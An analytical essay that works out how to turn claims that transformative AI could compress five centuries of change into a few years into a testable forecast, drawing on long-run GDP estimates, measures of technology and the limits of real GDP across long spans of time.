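# Measuring how much the world has changed since 1500, and what it implies for forecasts of transformative AI

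## The five-century claim and how to state it so that it can be tested

The five-century claim is the forecast that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will, within years or decades, change the world at least as much as everything that has happened since 1500. Researchers and funders who work on the risks of AI make this claim, and at least one head of a leading AI laboratory has said something close to it. They usually use it to give newcomers a sense of the stakes, but it is also a claim about quantities, which people can test if they settle a few details in advance.

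George Rosenfeld (2026) states the claim most plainly in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, which he wrote for friends and family who were new to the arguments. Rosenfeld is a deputy director at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic funder with a programme on AI risk. He asks readers to think how different the world looks now compared to 1500, listing modern medicine, electricity, the internet, nuclear weapons and space travel, and then to imagine "that scale of change happening not over five centuries, but over five years". Just before this, he calls it "plausible" that hundreds of years of progress could fit into months or years, but only if AI becomes able to do practically everything people can do. He also warns there that this is a minority view, which most economists do not yet take seriously.

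Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster and senior adviser at the same funder, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that there is a "pretty good chance" the world of 2050 will differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She described this as 10,000 years of progress instead of 25. By contrast, she thinks most people expect 2050 to differ from now about as much as 2025 differed from 2000, with somewhat better medicine and slightly longer lives.

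In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that AI able to speed up research "could drive a century of technological progress over just a few years". Most of their argument concerns a century of progress in a decade, which they think is more likely than not. A footnote adds that a century may be an understatement, and that the better comparison may be the last thousand years, which included the printing press, calculus and the steam engine.

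### Three claims under one wording

These are three different claims, not more and less enthusiastic versions of one forecast, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

Rosenfeld describes as much change as there has been since 1500, in a hundredth of the time. Cotra describes a larger change, as great as the one between hunter-gatherers and us, but allows five times as long for it as Rosenfeld does. The change since hunter-gatherers includes the change since 1500 and that of about 9,500 earlier years, so on any indicator that rose during both periods, her 2050 is further from today than Rosenfeld's imagined world is.

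Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is unusual in giving separate numbers for the size and the speed of the change he expects from AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him describing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at any intellectual task) as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", over a decade instead of a century. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times the average pace, so a listener who takes in only one of the tens underestimates the pace by a factor of ten.

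MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is about technology and does not by itself imply an equal change in how people live. They use "technological progress" broadly, to cover new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. These can accumulate without any change in people's working day or government. They acknowledge this under the heading "asymmetric acceleration", where they argue that speeding up technology amounts to slowing down whatever does not speed up with it. In their thought experiment, the twentieth century's inventions arrive on schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also give a small real example from 2020, when the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules required fifteen days' public notice,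 which faster research would not shorten.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats overall progress as an average across fields. By this measure, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could amount to a century's worth in a decade even if medicine did not advance, in which case life expectancy might barely change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect upheaval outside the laboratory, and they mention that much longer healthy lives could follow. But a reader can consistently accept what they say about technology and reject the five-century claim. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contains a mild example. When AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person, the company's staff found it strange "how much daily life just kept going". One milestone proves little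 about later and larger ones, but this one shows that a long-awaited technical event can happen without changing daily life much.

### Transformative AI, output and doublings

Most writing on this subject uses the term transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the world are at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for Open Philanthropy as AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He conceded that this leaves a lot of room for judgment and added a second definition that is easier to check. AI meets the second definition if it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do, unaided and for about what people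 cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology also qualify if they become the main driver of a transition that large.

Only the test about jobs and wages avoids the phrase "comparable to", because it measures what AI can do rather than whether the world has changed.

The definition's vagueness has bothered people ever since. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "far from obvious" what change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would mean. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition picture something much too small. To show how large a change he had in mind, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. On those measures,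 the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

Later writers have defined transformative AI differently. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal reserve the term for AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment) to at least three to five times its historical rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes Karnofsky's wording alongside a far stricter condition, that machines do every economically valuable task better than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* avoids the term and reports where people place AI on a ranked scale of impact. Among the experts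 who answered both the first and eighth rounds, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Such a scale ranks technologies but doesn't measure how much bigger one is than another, so it can't support a comparison with five centuries of change.

The change since 1500 includes the Industrial Revolution and everything after it. So AI could be transformative and the five-century claim could still be false, by a margin that depends on when one thinks the Industrial Revolution ended.

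The most common measure of an economy's output is real GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Real GDP per person is real GDP divided by the population, and the growth rate of either is the percentage by which it rises in a year. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra puts growth in the most advanced economies at about 2% a year over the last century or so, and growth around 3000 BC at perhaps 0.1%. Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in output. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% a year but takes nearly 700 years to double at 0.1%.

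Growth of 2% a year multiplies output about sevenfold over a century, while growth of 0.1% a year raises it by a tenth. "A century of progress" therefore specifies an amount only if the speaker says which century. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean a hundred years at roughly the rate of the last hundred. "Ten thousand years of progress" is much harder to define, because growth was slow for most of the past ten thousand years.

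Counting doublings is the standard way to put fast and slow periods on one scale. The number of times a starting value *a* must double to reach a final value *b* is log₂(*b*/*a*). Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings. A century at 2% annual growth contains 2.9 doublings and a century at 0.1% contains 0.14, so the fast century has about twenty times as much growth on this scale.

It also matters which quantity is doubling. Rosenfeld relies on a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of software task an AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That is about ten doublings in six years, or roughly a thousandfold increase. An economy growing at 2% a year grows by about an eighth over the same period. Rosenfeld cautions that such scores are hard to translate into effects on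 the world, and that those effects have so far been modest.

### What to fix before measuring

A gap here means the measured difference between two eras on one stated indicator, so we first need to define when each era begins and ends. Rosenfeld's five years begin whenever AI gets powerful enough, so there is no calendar year by which we could show he was wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade when AI's total research effort equals humanity's, but people could still disagree about when that happened after the decade was over. Cotra names 2050, so people can check the claim then.

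Even a forecast with a date can be ambiguous. Open Philanthropy once gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that this meant a decent chance that an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would be more or less "locked" in by then, not necessarily that it would have happened. Nobody could observe in 2036 whether a future impact was locked in, so the deadline has to apply to the change itself.

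The historical period also needs fixed start and end dates. *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa* (Easterly 2009) shows how the choice of baseline can affect measured progress. The United Nations agreed these goals for reducing poverty in 2000, with 2015 as the target year, but measured progress from 1990. Africa had a bad 1990s, so it had to make up the ground it lost that decade before it could show any success. In the five-century claim, the problem is the end date, "today". If AI starts to raise output sharply in 2028 and someone in 2030 measures the change "from 1500 to today", the first AI gains count as historical change and raise the threshold that AI-driven change has to meet. Ending the historical period at 2025 prevents this.

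The claim also depends on whose world is being measured. The 2% in Cotra's account is growth at the frontier, in the richest economies, and the world average need not follow it. A typical person may do worse than either. If a hundred people have equal incomes and ten of them become twenty times richer, the average nearly triples while the other ninety incomes stay the same. This matters here because *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that without some redistributive policy, a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres, will probably capture the gains. Any of the three choices (world average, richest region, typical person) is defensible as long as the comparison uses the same one throughout. Comparing the whole world in 1500 with California in 2040 would mix differences between regions with change over time.

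A forecaster also has to say whether the claim is about total change or speed. AI might push growth past anything on record for three years and then stall, which would satisfy a claim about speed but fall far short of one about total change. Or the full five centuries' worth of change might arrive by 2150, gradually enough that few people would be alarmed. The claim as Rosenfeld and Cotra put it needs both an amount of change and a date by which it has happened.

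### Four ways to count one gap

The choice of how to measure change is the one that most easily reverses the answer, and people tend to make it without noticing. Four measures are common. The difference is the later value minus the earlier one, and the ratio is the later value divided by the earlier one. The number of doublings is how many times the earlier value must double to reach the later one. The share of remaining room, which applies only to indicators with a maximum, is the fraction of the initial gap to that maximum that has closed.

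Suppose, using invented figures, that 4% of the world's people lived within an hour of a working hospital in 1500, that 32% do today, and that AI will raise the share to 96% by 2050. Would the change between now and 2050 be as large as the change since 1500?

| Way of counting | 1500 to today (4% to 32%) | Today to 2050 (32% to 96%) | As large as the past change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 28 points | 64 points | Yes, 2.3 times as large |
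| Ratio | 8-fold | 3-fold | No |
| Doublings | 3 | 1.6 | No, about half as large |
| Share of remaining room | 29% | 94% | Yes, 3.2 times as large |

Ratios and doublings always rank changes in the same order, because the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. The advantage of doublings is that they add up. Three doublings followed by 1.6 make 4.6 over the whole period, so calling the second change "about half as large" as the first has a clear meaning.

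The same method gives the opposite result if we count the people who do *not* live near a hospital. Their share goes from 96% to 68% to 4%, so the past change is half a halving and the coming one is a little over four halvings. The future change is now eight times the size of the past one, rather than about half.

Easterly found this in real data. Africa was falling behind other developing regions by the proportion of people *without* clean water, which the Millennium Development Goals tracked, but catching up by the proportion *with* clean water, which development agencies had used for years. The difference in percentage points was shrinking on either measure. His shorter account, NYU DRI's *Was Africa set up to fail on the Millennium Development Goals?* (2010), points out that there are five ways to combine these choices and that the goals used four of them.

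According to Easterly, the correct way of counting depends on how much one values gains at different starting points. If Latin America cuts poverty from 10% to 5% and Africa cuts it from 50% to 35%, the Latin American cut is proportionally larger, but the African cut reaches three times as large a share of the population. He looked for an argument for either standard and found that nobody had made one.

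For the five-century claim, there is at least a good reason not to measure change by simple differences when an indicator has no ceiling. Suppose income per person has risen tenfold since 1500, from 1 to 10, a difference of 9. Adding another 9 requires only a rise from 10 to 19, which takes about 32 years at an ordinary 2% a year. By this measure, the five-century claim would come true before 2060 without any help from AI. If we count doublings instead, income has to rise tenfold again, from 10 to 100, which is much closer to what people mean when they say the world will change as much again.

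### Indicators with a ceiling

Counting doublings also fails when an indicator has a maximum. Once more than half of adults can read, the literacy rate cannot double. Easterly makes the same point about a worldwide goal of doubling primary school completion. In the hospital example, the figure is 32%, so it can rise at most 3.1-fold. Repeating its past eightfold rise would take it to 256%, so the answer in the table is "no" regardless of what AI does.

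The economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura addresses this problem in *Augmented Human Development*, which measures welfare around the world since the late nineteenth century. He notes that health and education indicators have bounds, while income has no known upper limit. He compares a rise in life expectancy from 30 to 40 years with one from 70 to 80. The UN's Human Development Index scores life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years. The first gain doubles a country's health score, from 0.15 to 0.31. The second raises it by only a fifth, from 0.77 to 0.92, which makes countries that already do well look as if they have nearly stopped improving.

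He corrects for this with a formula that Nanak Kakwani proposed in 1993:

I = [ln(M − M₀) − ln(M − x)] / ln(M − M₀)

Here *x* is the observed value, *M* the ceiling and *M₀* the floor. The index depends on *x* through the remaining shortfall, *M* − *x*. Going from 30 to 40 years reduces the shortfall from 55 years to 45, while going from 70 to 80 reduces it from 15 to 5, a cut of two thirds. With the UN's floor and ceiling, the index rises by about 0.05 in the first case and 0.26 in the second, so the later gain counts for more than five times as much as the earlier one. In effect, Kakwani's formula measures progress by how many times the shortfall halves, just as growth without a ceiling can be measured in doublings.

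Remaining room has its own weakness, because it exaggerates small changes in an indicator that is near its ceiling. If literacy rises from 98% to 99.5%, three quarters of the remaining room has closed, and a forecaster could claim a change as large as the spread of reading itself, even though very few lives would be different. An indicator that has almost reached its ceiling is no use to either side of the argument and should be excluded.

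Some ceilings are also only conventions. Literacy cannot exceed 100%, but officials chose the 85-year ceiling on life expectancy in the UN index. If AI raised life expectancy to 100, *M* − *x* would be negative, its logarithm would be undefined, and the formula would fail in the very case that most interests forecasters. Lifespan is better measured in years gained, which requires no ceiling.

Ratios also fail for anything that starts at zero, as much of Rosenfeld's list did in 1500, from electricity to space travel. They will fail in the same way for whatever AI brings that does not exist yet. A forecaster who can add such things to the list afterwards can always claim to have been right. Fixing the list in advance prevents this but will miss some real change. The standard figures will miss more, because GDP leaves out much of the value of free digital goods and better quality, as Agrawal,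 Brynjolfsson and Korinek observe in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. A fixed list is still the better choice, because the forecaster can state beforehand that it will miss some change.

A fair test should therefore rely mostly on indicators that could still rise a great deal, and measure their growth in doublings. It should use remaining room only for indicators that have a true ceiling and are still far from it.

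### The claim in testable form

The claim still needs a probability. "Plausible" and "a pretty good chance" are compatible with almost any outcome, and "more likely than not" means only a probability above 50%. Karnofsky did better in 2016, when he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, because other people can score a forecast that includes a number.

The version below combines Rosenfeld's five-year period with Cotra's deadline. Because it accepts any five-year period before 2051, nobody has to agree on when AI became powerful. It leaves out the question of cause, on the assumption that few things other than AI could change the world this much in five years. It covers five dimensions: output, energy, lifespan, institutions and everyday life. The threshold of four out of five is a convention, and another would work as long as the forecaster fixed it beforehand.

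> In some run of five consecutive years ending no later than 31 December 2050, the world will change at least as much as it did from 1500 to 2025. The claim is true if at least four of five dimensions, including output, pass their tests during that run, and false otherwise. Output passes if real GDP per person doubles at least as many times as it did from 1500 to 2025. Energy passes if the same is true of energy capture, which is all the energy people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and materials, per person per day. Lifespan passes if period life expectancy, the average length of life if a given year's death rates at every age lasted for ever, rises by at least as many years as it did from 1500 to 2025. For institutions and everyday life, the forecaster names one indicator each before the end of 2026. An indicator with no ceiling must double at least as many times as it did from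 1500 to 2025. An indicator with a ceiling must start the run below 90% of that ceiling and close at least as large a share of the remaining gap to it as it closed from 1500 to 2025. All figures are world averages, and the run must start from levels no lower than those of 2025, so that recovery from a disaster does not count. The forecaster publishes the historical figures with the claim and gives it a probability of *p* per cent.

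## Output: how far production and technology have risen since 1500

The output test requires the number of times real GDP per person doubled between 1500 and 2025. No government measured GDP in 1500, so economic historians estimate it from wages, prices, harvests and population. Most of their estimates imply that the average person now produces between twelve and eighteen times as much as in 1500, which is about four doublings. The figures for 1500 are very uncertain, but even a twofold error would change the count by only one doubling. The count changes much more if we measure technology instead of output per person, because for most of history better technology led to more people, not richer ones.

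### How to estimate income in 1500

The best evidence comes from the few governments that surveyed a whole territory for tax, because historians can use those surveys to add up incomes more or less directly. The Maddison Project, a group of scholars continuing the economist Angus Maddison's work on long-run growth, names England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514 in its notes in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024).

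For most others, they work indirectly. They infer how much food people ate from wages and food prices, then multiply by population and adjust for trade to get farm output. They use the share of people who lived in towns to estimate how much the rest of the economy produced. To take invented figures, if farm output was $600 per person and the town share suggests that farming was 70% of the economy, income per person was about $860. If farming was only 60% of the economy, income per person was $1,000.

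Maddison distrusted wages as a guide to income, since wages are only part of income and people can change how much they work. In *The First Update of the Maddison Project*, Bolt and van Zanden (2013) find that wages and incomes diverged in Europe before 1800. They attribute this to changes in working hours, the share of people who worked and the structure of the economy. A family whose daily wage falls can keep its income up by working more days, so a historian looking only at wages would wrongly think it had become poorer.

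Where even wage records are missing, historians fall back on subsistence, the income below which people cannot stay alive for long. Bolt and van Zanden put it at $250 to $300 a year in 1990 international dollars, each of which buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in 1990. In *How Much Wealthier Are We Today Than Our Counterparts of the Past*, the economic historian Bradford DeLong (2022) looked for physical evidence of how far above this level people lived, and settled on $900 a year, in more recent prices, for the typical farming society. Skeletons show that poor nutrition cost the typical child three inches or more of adult height. About a third of families also failed to raise a surviving son, although sons were a main source of social power.

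An earlier paper, DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), used population growth instead. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held in earlier centuries and used it to estimate income from population growth. This method gives about $340 per person for a world with almost no population growth. His figure for 1500 is $512, which corresponds to population growth of roughly 0.15% a year.

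Maddison relied more on assumption. According to DeLong, he preferred to assume that from 1500 to 1820 income per person stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew by 0.2% a year in Western Europe. Bolt and van Zanden say he published numbers even where they had no solid basis because he expected other scholars to try to prove him wrong, and many did.

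### What the main series give

Joining two versions of the Maddison data gives a 16-fold rise in world income per person between 1500 and 2020. The newest release of the Maddison Project covers 169 countries up to 2022 and has close to 2,800 data points for the years before 1820, compared with 158 in Maddison's original. But its regional estimates start in 1820, so it has no new world figure for 1500. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) therefore takes growth before 1820 from the last database that Maddison finished himself, which put world income per person at $566 in 1500 and $667 in 1820. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports a rise of 1,271%, or 13.7-fold, between 1820 and 2020.

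Stephen Broadberry and colleagues built an annual series of British GDP per person that goes back to 1270, covering only England before 1700. The Maddison Project uses this series. Its 2020 release gives $1,697 for England in 1500 and $38,058 for the United Kingdom in 2018, both in 2011 prices.

| Series | 1500 | Latest year | Rise | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, Maddison's own | $566 | $7,614 (2008) | 13-fold | 3.7 |
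| World, Maddison to 1820, then Maddison Project | $566 | about $9,100 (2020) | 16-fold | 4.0 |
| World, DeLong 1998, without new goods | $512 | $6,103 (2000) | 12-fold | 3.6 |
| World, DeLong 1998, preferred | $138 | $6,539 (2000) | 47-fold | 5.6 |
| Britain, Broadberry and colleagues, then Maddison Project (2011 prices) | $1,697 | $38,058 (2018) | 22-fold | 4.5 |

DeLong's preferred series is the outlier because he multiplies growth since 1800 by about four to allow for goods that did not exist then. Without that adjustment, he and Maddison nearly agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeLong took his figures for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries from Maddison and separately estimated only income before 1820. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of long-run data from What We Owe the Future, found no other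 serious attempts at a world series.

World GDP per person had risen 16-fold by 2020, and five more years of growth at 2% would add 0.14 of a doubling. A reasonable threshold for the test as stated is therefore 4.2 doublings, or an 18-fold rise.

### How wrong the figure for 1500 could be

If true income in 1500 was *k* times the estimate, the gap shrinks by log₂ *k* doublings. Even if the estimate is half the true income, the gap shrinks by only one doubling.

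The largest revision so far concerns Western Europe. Maddison estimated its income per person in 1500 at $771, but the average of the six countries for which Bolt and van Zanden had new data is $1,255. Even Spain, the poorest of the six at $846, was above Maddison's average for the region. England was at $1,134, Holland at $1,454 and northern Italy at $1,503. The revision removes 0.7 of a doubling from Western Europe's growth since 1500. Its effect on the world figure is smaller because Western Europe produced only 18% of the world's output in 1500, according to Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* It raises the world's income in 1500 by 11% and removes 0.15 of a doubling from the world's growth.

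Asia matters more, because it produced about 65% of the total. Broadberry, Guan and Li put Chinese income in 1500 at $858, compared with Maddison's $600, and the newest release uses their work for China before 1661. Together with the European revision, this makes the world of 1500 22% richer than Maddison thought and lowers the gap by 0.3 of a doubling. Some of Maddison's critics, including Andre Gunder Frank, thought his figures for Asia might be too low by a factor of two. Doubling them for all of Asia except Japan, and keeping his figures for Europe, would lower the world gap by 0.7 of a doubling. Bolt and van Zanden thought later research on India, Indonesia, Japan and China had mostly supported Maddison, but they were writing before the higher Chinese figures for 1500 appeared.

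The average income in 1500 cannot have been much below $300, because people could not have subsisted on much less. An average of $300 would add 0.9 of a doubling to the estimated growth since then. If everyone had been as rich as a northern Italian, the estimate would fall by 1.4 doublings. Both extremes are unlikely, and a plausible range for growth in the world's average income is perhaps three to four and a half doublings.

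Errors in modern figures also distort estimates for earlier periods, because historians usually start from a recent level of income and divide by the growth since. Overstating annual growth by 0.2 of a percentage point for 140 years makes the starting income about a quarter too low. For example, when the Maddison Project combined price comparisons from 2011 with official Chinese growth rates, China's estimated income between 1890 and the early 1950s came out well below subsistence, which is impossible for so long a period. The project adopted lower growth rates by the economist Harry Wu, and *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) keeps the 1990 price comparisons as the basis for earlier years.

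The project's members decided to mark each number by its origin, from official statistics down to "guestimates" in red. They don't publish margins of error, because they thought these would seem more objective than they were.

### When more people absorb the gains

Income per person is a poor guide to technology in a farming society. If farmers find a better plough or crop, they grow more food, and for a while people eat better. More children survive, so the population grows and each family has less land, until income falls back to near its old level. The economist Thomas Malthus described this mechanism, and wherever it operates, the lasting result of an invention is a larger population.

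Average income can hide large gains in technology. DeLong's *75,000 Years of Human Population & Average Income* puts it at $900 a year in both 3000 BC and AD 800, while the population rose from 15 million to 220 million. To support about fifteen times as many people on the same planet at the same standard of living, people must have known more about farming and about organising themselves. Average income hides less after 1500, but still a lot. Between 1500 and 1770 it rose by 10%, from $1,000 to $1,100, while the population rose by 82%.

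Population is also a practical measure to look at. Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003) calls it the most comprehensive evidence for the centuries before 1820, when output grew mostly because there were more people, each producing about as much as before.

DeLong's technology index combines income with population. It starts from a simple growth model:

y = κ^θ × H × (R/P)^(1/γ)

Here *y* is income per person, *κ* the amount of capital (buildings, tools and other equipment) relative to yearly output, *H* the value of humanity's useful ideas, *R* natural resources and *P* population. The exponent *θ* measures how much capital matters, and *γ* measures how much ideas matter relative to resources. DeLong treats *R* as fixed. He also treats *κ* as fixed, because he believes that capital has been worth about three years' output since shortly after the invention of agriculture. Finally, he sets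 *γ* to 2. The constants then drop out, which leaves

H ∝ y × √P

so technology is average income times the square root of population. Under this formula, doubling the population with no new ideas lowers everyone's income by 29%, because each person has half the resources. If population doubles and income stays the same, technology must have improved by 41%. In growth rates, as DeLong (2026) puts it in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, technology grows at the rate of income per person plus half the rate of population.

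Applied to 1500–1770, the formula turns a 10% rise in income into a 49% rise in technology.

### A 59-fold rise, and how much depends on the square root

In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong sets the index to 1.0 in 1870 and gives values of 0.46 for 1500, 0.71 for 1770 and 27.1 for 2024. The index therefore rose 59-fold from 1500 to 2024, which is 5.9 doublings. About 1.1 of those doublings came before 1870 and 4.8 came after.

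The figure of 27.1 is less precise than its three digits suggest. The older table lists income per person of $1,000 and a population of 480 million in 1500, and $12,000 and 7.8 billion in 2020. The formula gives a 48-fold rise from these figures, but the index in the table's next column rises 58-fold. The growth rates in DeLong's 2026 lecture notes compound to a rise of about 54-fold by 2025. He calls all of these figures guesses, and "not just empirically but conceptually shaky". The versions differ by less than a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the effect of using the square root of population in the formula.

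DeLong describes the square root as a balance between two extremes and does not insist on it. If the power of population is 0, crowding does no harm, so twice as many people produce twice as much, and income per person is the right measure of technology. If the power is 1, extra people add nothing to output because resources limit it, and total world output is the right measure. To compare these cases, we can take the 59-fold rise as given, assume population has risen 17-fold since 1500, and recompute the rise in technology for each power.

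| Power of population | What the measure becomes | Rise, 1500 to 2024 | Doublings | Doublings after 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Income per person | 14-fold | 3.8 | 3.4 (90%) |
| ½ | DeLong's technology index | 59-fold | 5.9 | 4.8 (81%) |
| 1 | Total world output | 243-fold | 7.9 | 6.1 (77%) |

The result ranges from 14-fold to just under 250-fold depending on the exponent, so the choice of exponent affects it more than all of historians' disagreements about incomes in 1500. No experiment can determine the right value, and it may not be constant. Land limits a modern economy much less than it limited a farming one, which is a reason to use a lower exponent for recent times. If we use an exponent of one half until 1870 and zero after that, the rise since 1500 is 24-fold, or 4.6 doublings.

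The choice between income per person and the technology index matters even more for a forecast than the table suggests. The world's population will hardly change over five years, so any rise in the index has to come from income. Matching the past rise in income per person would take a 14- to 18-fold increase, but matching the past rise in the technology index would take an almost 59-fold increase in income per person. The output test uses real GDP per person and so has the lower threshold, which is right for a claim about how much people produce and consume. A claim that AI will match five centuries of *technological* progress implies nearly six doublings of income per person, rather than about four.

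### Most of the five centuries is the last 155 years

The exponent affects the size of the gap much more than its timing. With any exponent from 0 to 1, at least three quarters of the doublings since 1500 came after 1870. The mixed version, which ignores population after 1870, also gives three quarters. Maddison's figures for total output give the lowest share, 70%, partly because they stop in 1998.

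On DeLong's index, technology doubled about once every 330 years between 1500 and 1870, and has doubled about once every 32 years since. The period after 1870 makes up 29% of the time since 1500 but accounts for 81% of the doublings. Historians disagree about when the acceleration began. DeLong sees a fairly abrupt jump around 1870, whereas the Groningen centre dates the start of faster world growth to 1820. Starting the modern period earlier would only increase its share of the growth.

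On this measure, most of the change in the last five centuries happened in the last 155 years. Moving the starting date from 1500 to 1870 cuts 370 years from the comparison but lowers the threshold only from 5.9 doublings to 4.8. A forecast of "five centuries in five years" therefore requires only about a quarter more doublings of output than "a century and a half in five years", though it covers more than three times as many years of history. Even without AI, matching the last five centuries would take much less than five centuries, because another 5.9 doublings would take about 190 years at the average pace since 1870.

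DeLong doubts that doublings of technology measure change equally well in every period. He accepts that before 1500, smaller advances had larger effects on how people ran their societies. He therefore experiments with dividing history into ages that begin at each half-doubling before 1500 and at each full doubling afterwards.

The same doubt applies to the centuries just after 1500. Between 1500 and 1770 the index rose by about half, as much as it now rises in about twenty years. In that time Spain and Portugal conquered much of the Americas, European traders shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, smallpox reached the Americas, and maize and potatoes reached the Old World. It's hard to believe that all this changed the world no more than the years since about 2005 have. If early doublings did change societies more than later ones, the world has changed more since 1500 than 5.9 modern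 doublings would change it. AI could then match the historical rise in output and still change the way people live together less than the past five centuries did.

The index also covers only what DeLong calls necessities and conveniences. It leaves out culture, the technologies that some people use to dominate others, and luxuries, by which he means things nobody could have owned or experienced before. He considers all three essential to judging how much has changed, but has not found a defensible way to put even a rough number on any of them.

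## Where output figures fail across long gaps

The luxuries that DeLong leaves out are a problem for every estimate of real GDP, and better records would not solve the problem. Real GDP combines different goods using a rule that gives consistent answers only if people's tastes take a particular form, which they don't. This matters little over a few years, but growth in real GDP may be a poor guide to how much better life has become over five centuries, or over a short period in which AI transforms what people can buy.

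### How real GDP combines unlike goods

If an economy produces more bread but fewer candles, whether it has grown depends on how much each of them counts. Statisticians weight each good by its share of spending. Leaving aside investment, government and foreign trade, real growth in a given year is

g = Σ σᵢ × gᵢ

Here *gᵢ* is the growth in the quantity of good *i*, and *σᵢ* is its share of all spending. If bread accounts for 20% of spending and people buy 1% more of it, bread adds 0.2% to real output.

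Spending shares change over time, so statisticians keep updating them and link each year's growth to the next, a method called chain-weighting. Valuing everything at one base year's prices instead gives absurd results when a price collapses. Jess Riedel gives an example in a comment on the economist Philip Trammell's essay *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and the world now makes almost 10²¹ of them a year. At 1949 prices they would be worth about $10²⁴, roughly ten billion times the world's actual output. Chain-weighting avoids this because once transistors are nearly free, making more of them adds little to spending and therefore little to measured growth.

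In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell, of the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that for the rule to work, everyone must have the same tastes, and those tastes must be homothetic. This means that a person with ten times the budget buys ten times as much of everything, so rich and poor divide their spending in the same proportions. In mathematical terms, a function *U* ranks every bundle of goods *x*, and multiplying the bundle by any number *k* multiplies *U* by *k*.

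The proof is short. Shoppers adjust their purchases until the ratio of any two prices equals the ratio of the goods' marginal utilities, the value to them of one more unit of each. If *Uᵢ* is the marginal utility of good *i*, its share of spending is therefore *Uᵢxᵢ* divided by the sum of the same product over all goods. For a function of this kind, a theorem of Euler's makes that sum equal to *U*. Putting these shares into the growth formula gives

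g = Σ (Uᵢxᵢ / U) × gᵢ = growth rate of U

So real growth equals the growth of *U*, and more real output is always better. The order of events doesn't matter, because *U* depends only on what people consume now. If one good's growth adds 1% this year and another's adds 2% next year, the total is about 3%, whichever good grows first.

In practice, people spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer. In Trammell's example, Elon Musk spends a smaller share on basic calories than a starving person does. This also applies across eras, since the average person in 1500 was poor enough to spend mostly on food, unlike the average person today.

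### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example starts with an economy that produces only food, and the supply grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. The supply of performances grows by only 1% a year, while food keeps growing at 5%. Trammell also assumes that there is a limit to how much people can enjoy either good, since nobody gets unlimited pleasure from eating apples or from hearing the same violin piece repeatedly in one day.

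As food becomes abundant, an extra meal is worth less, so people spend a growing share of their money on quartets. When they spend half on each, real GDP grows by 3% a year. Eventually nearly all spending goes on quartets and growth slows towards 1%. The invention of quartets causes no jump in GDP to offset this slowdown, because the first performances account for almost none of total spending.

People in the world with music have as much food as they would have had without it, and music as well, so they are better off. But output doubles seven times in a century at 5% growth and only 1.4 times at 1%, so by the standard measure the world without music eventually becomes far richer.

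Real GDP in this example is also path-dependent, meaning it depends on how the economy reached its present state as well as on what it now produces. Suppose people spend half their money on quartets for ten years, and output grows by 34% over that time instead of the 63% it would have grown with food alone. If the quartets then disappear, the loss can only reduce measured output further. The economy now produces exactly what it would have produced if nobody had ever invented quartets, but its measured output is lower.

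Economists who study price indexes have long known this. Trammell thinks most other economists have forgotten it, including many who work on long-run growth. A figure for world growth since 1500 comes from linking many shorter periods, so the 16-fold rise in income per person partly reflects the order in which new goods appeared and how fast each one's production grew afterwards.

### Full automation with or without a jump in GDP

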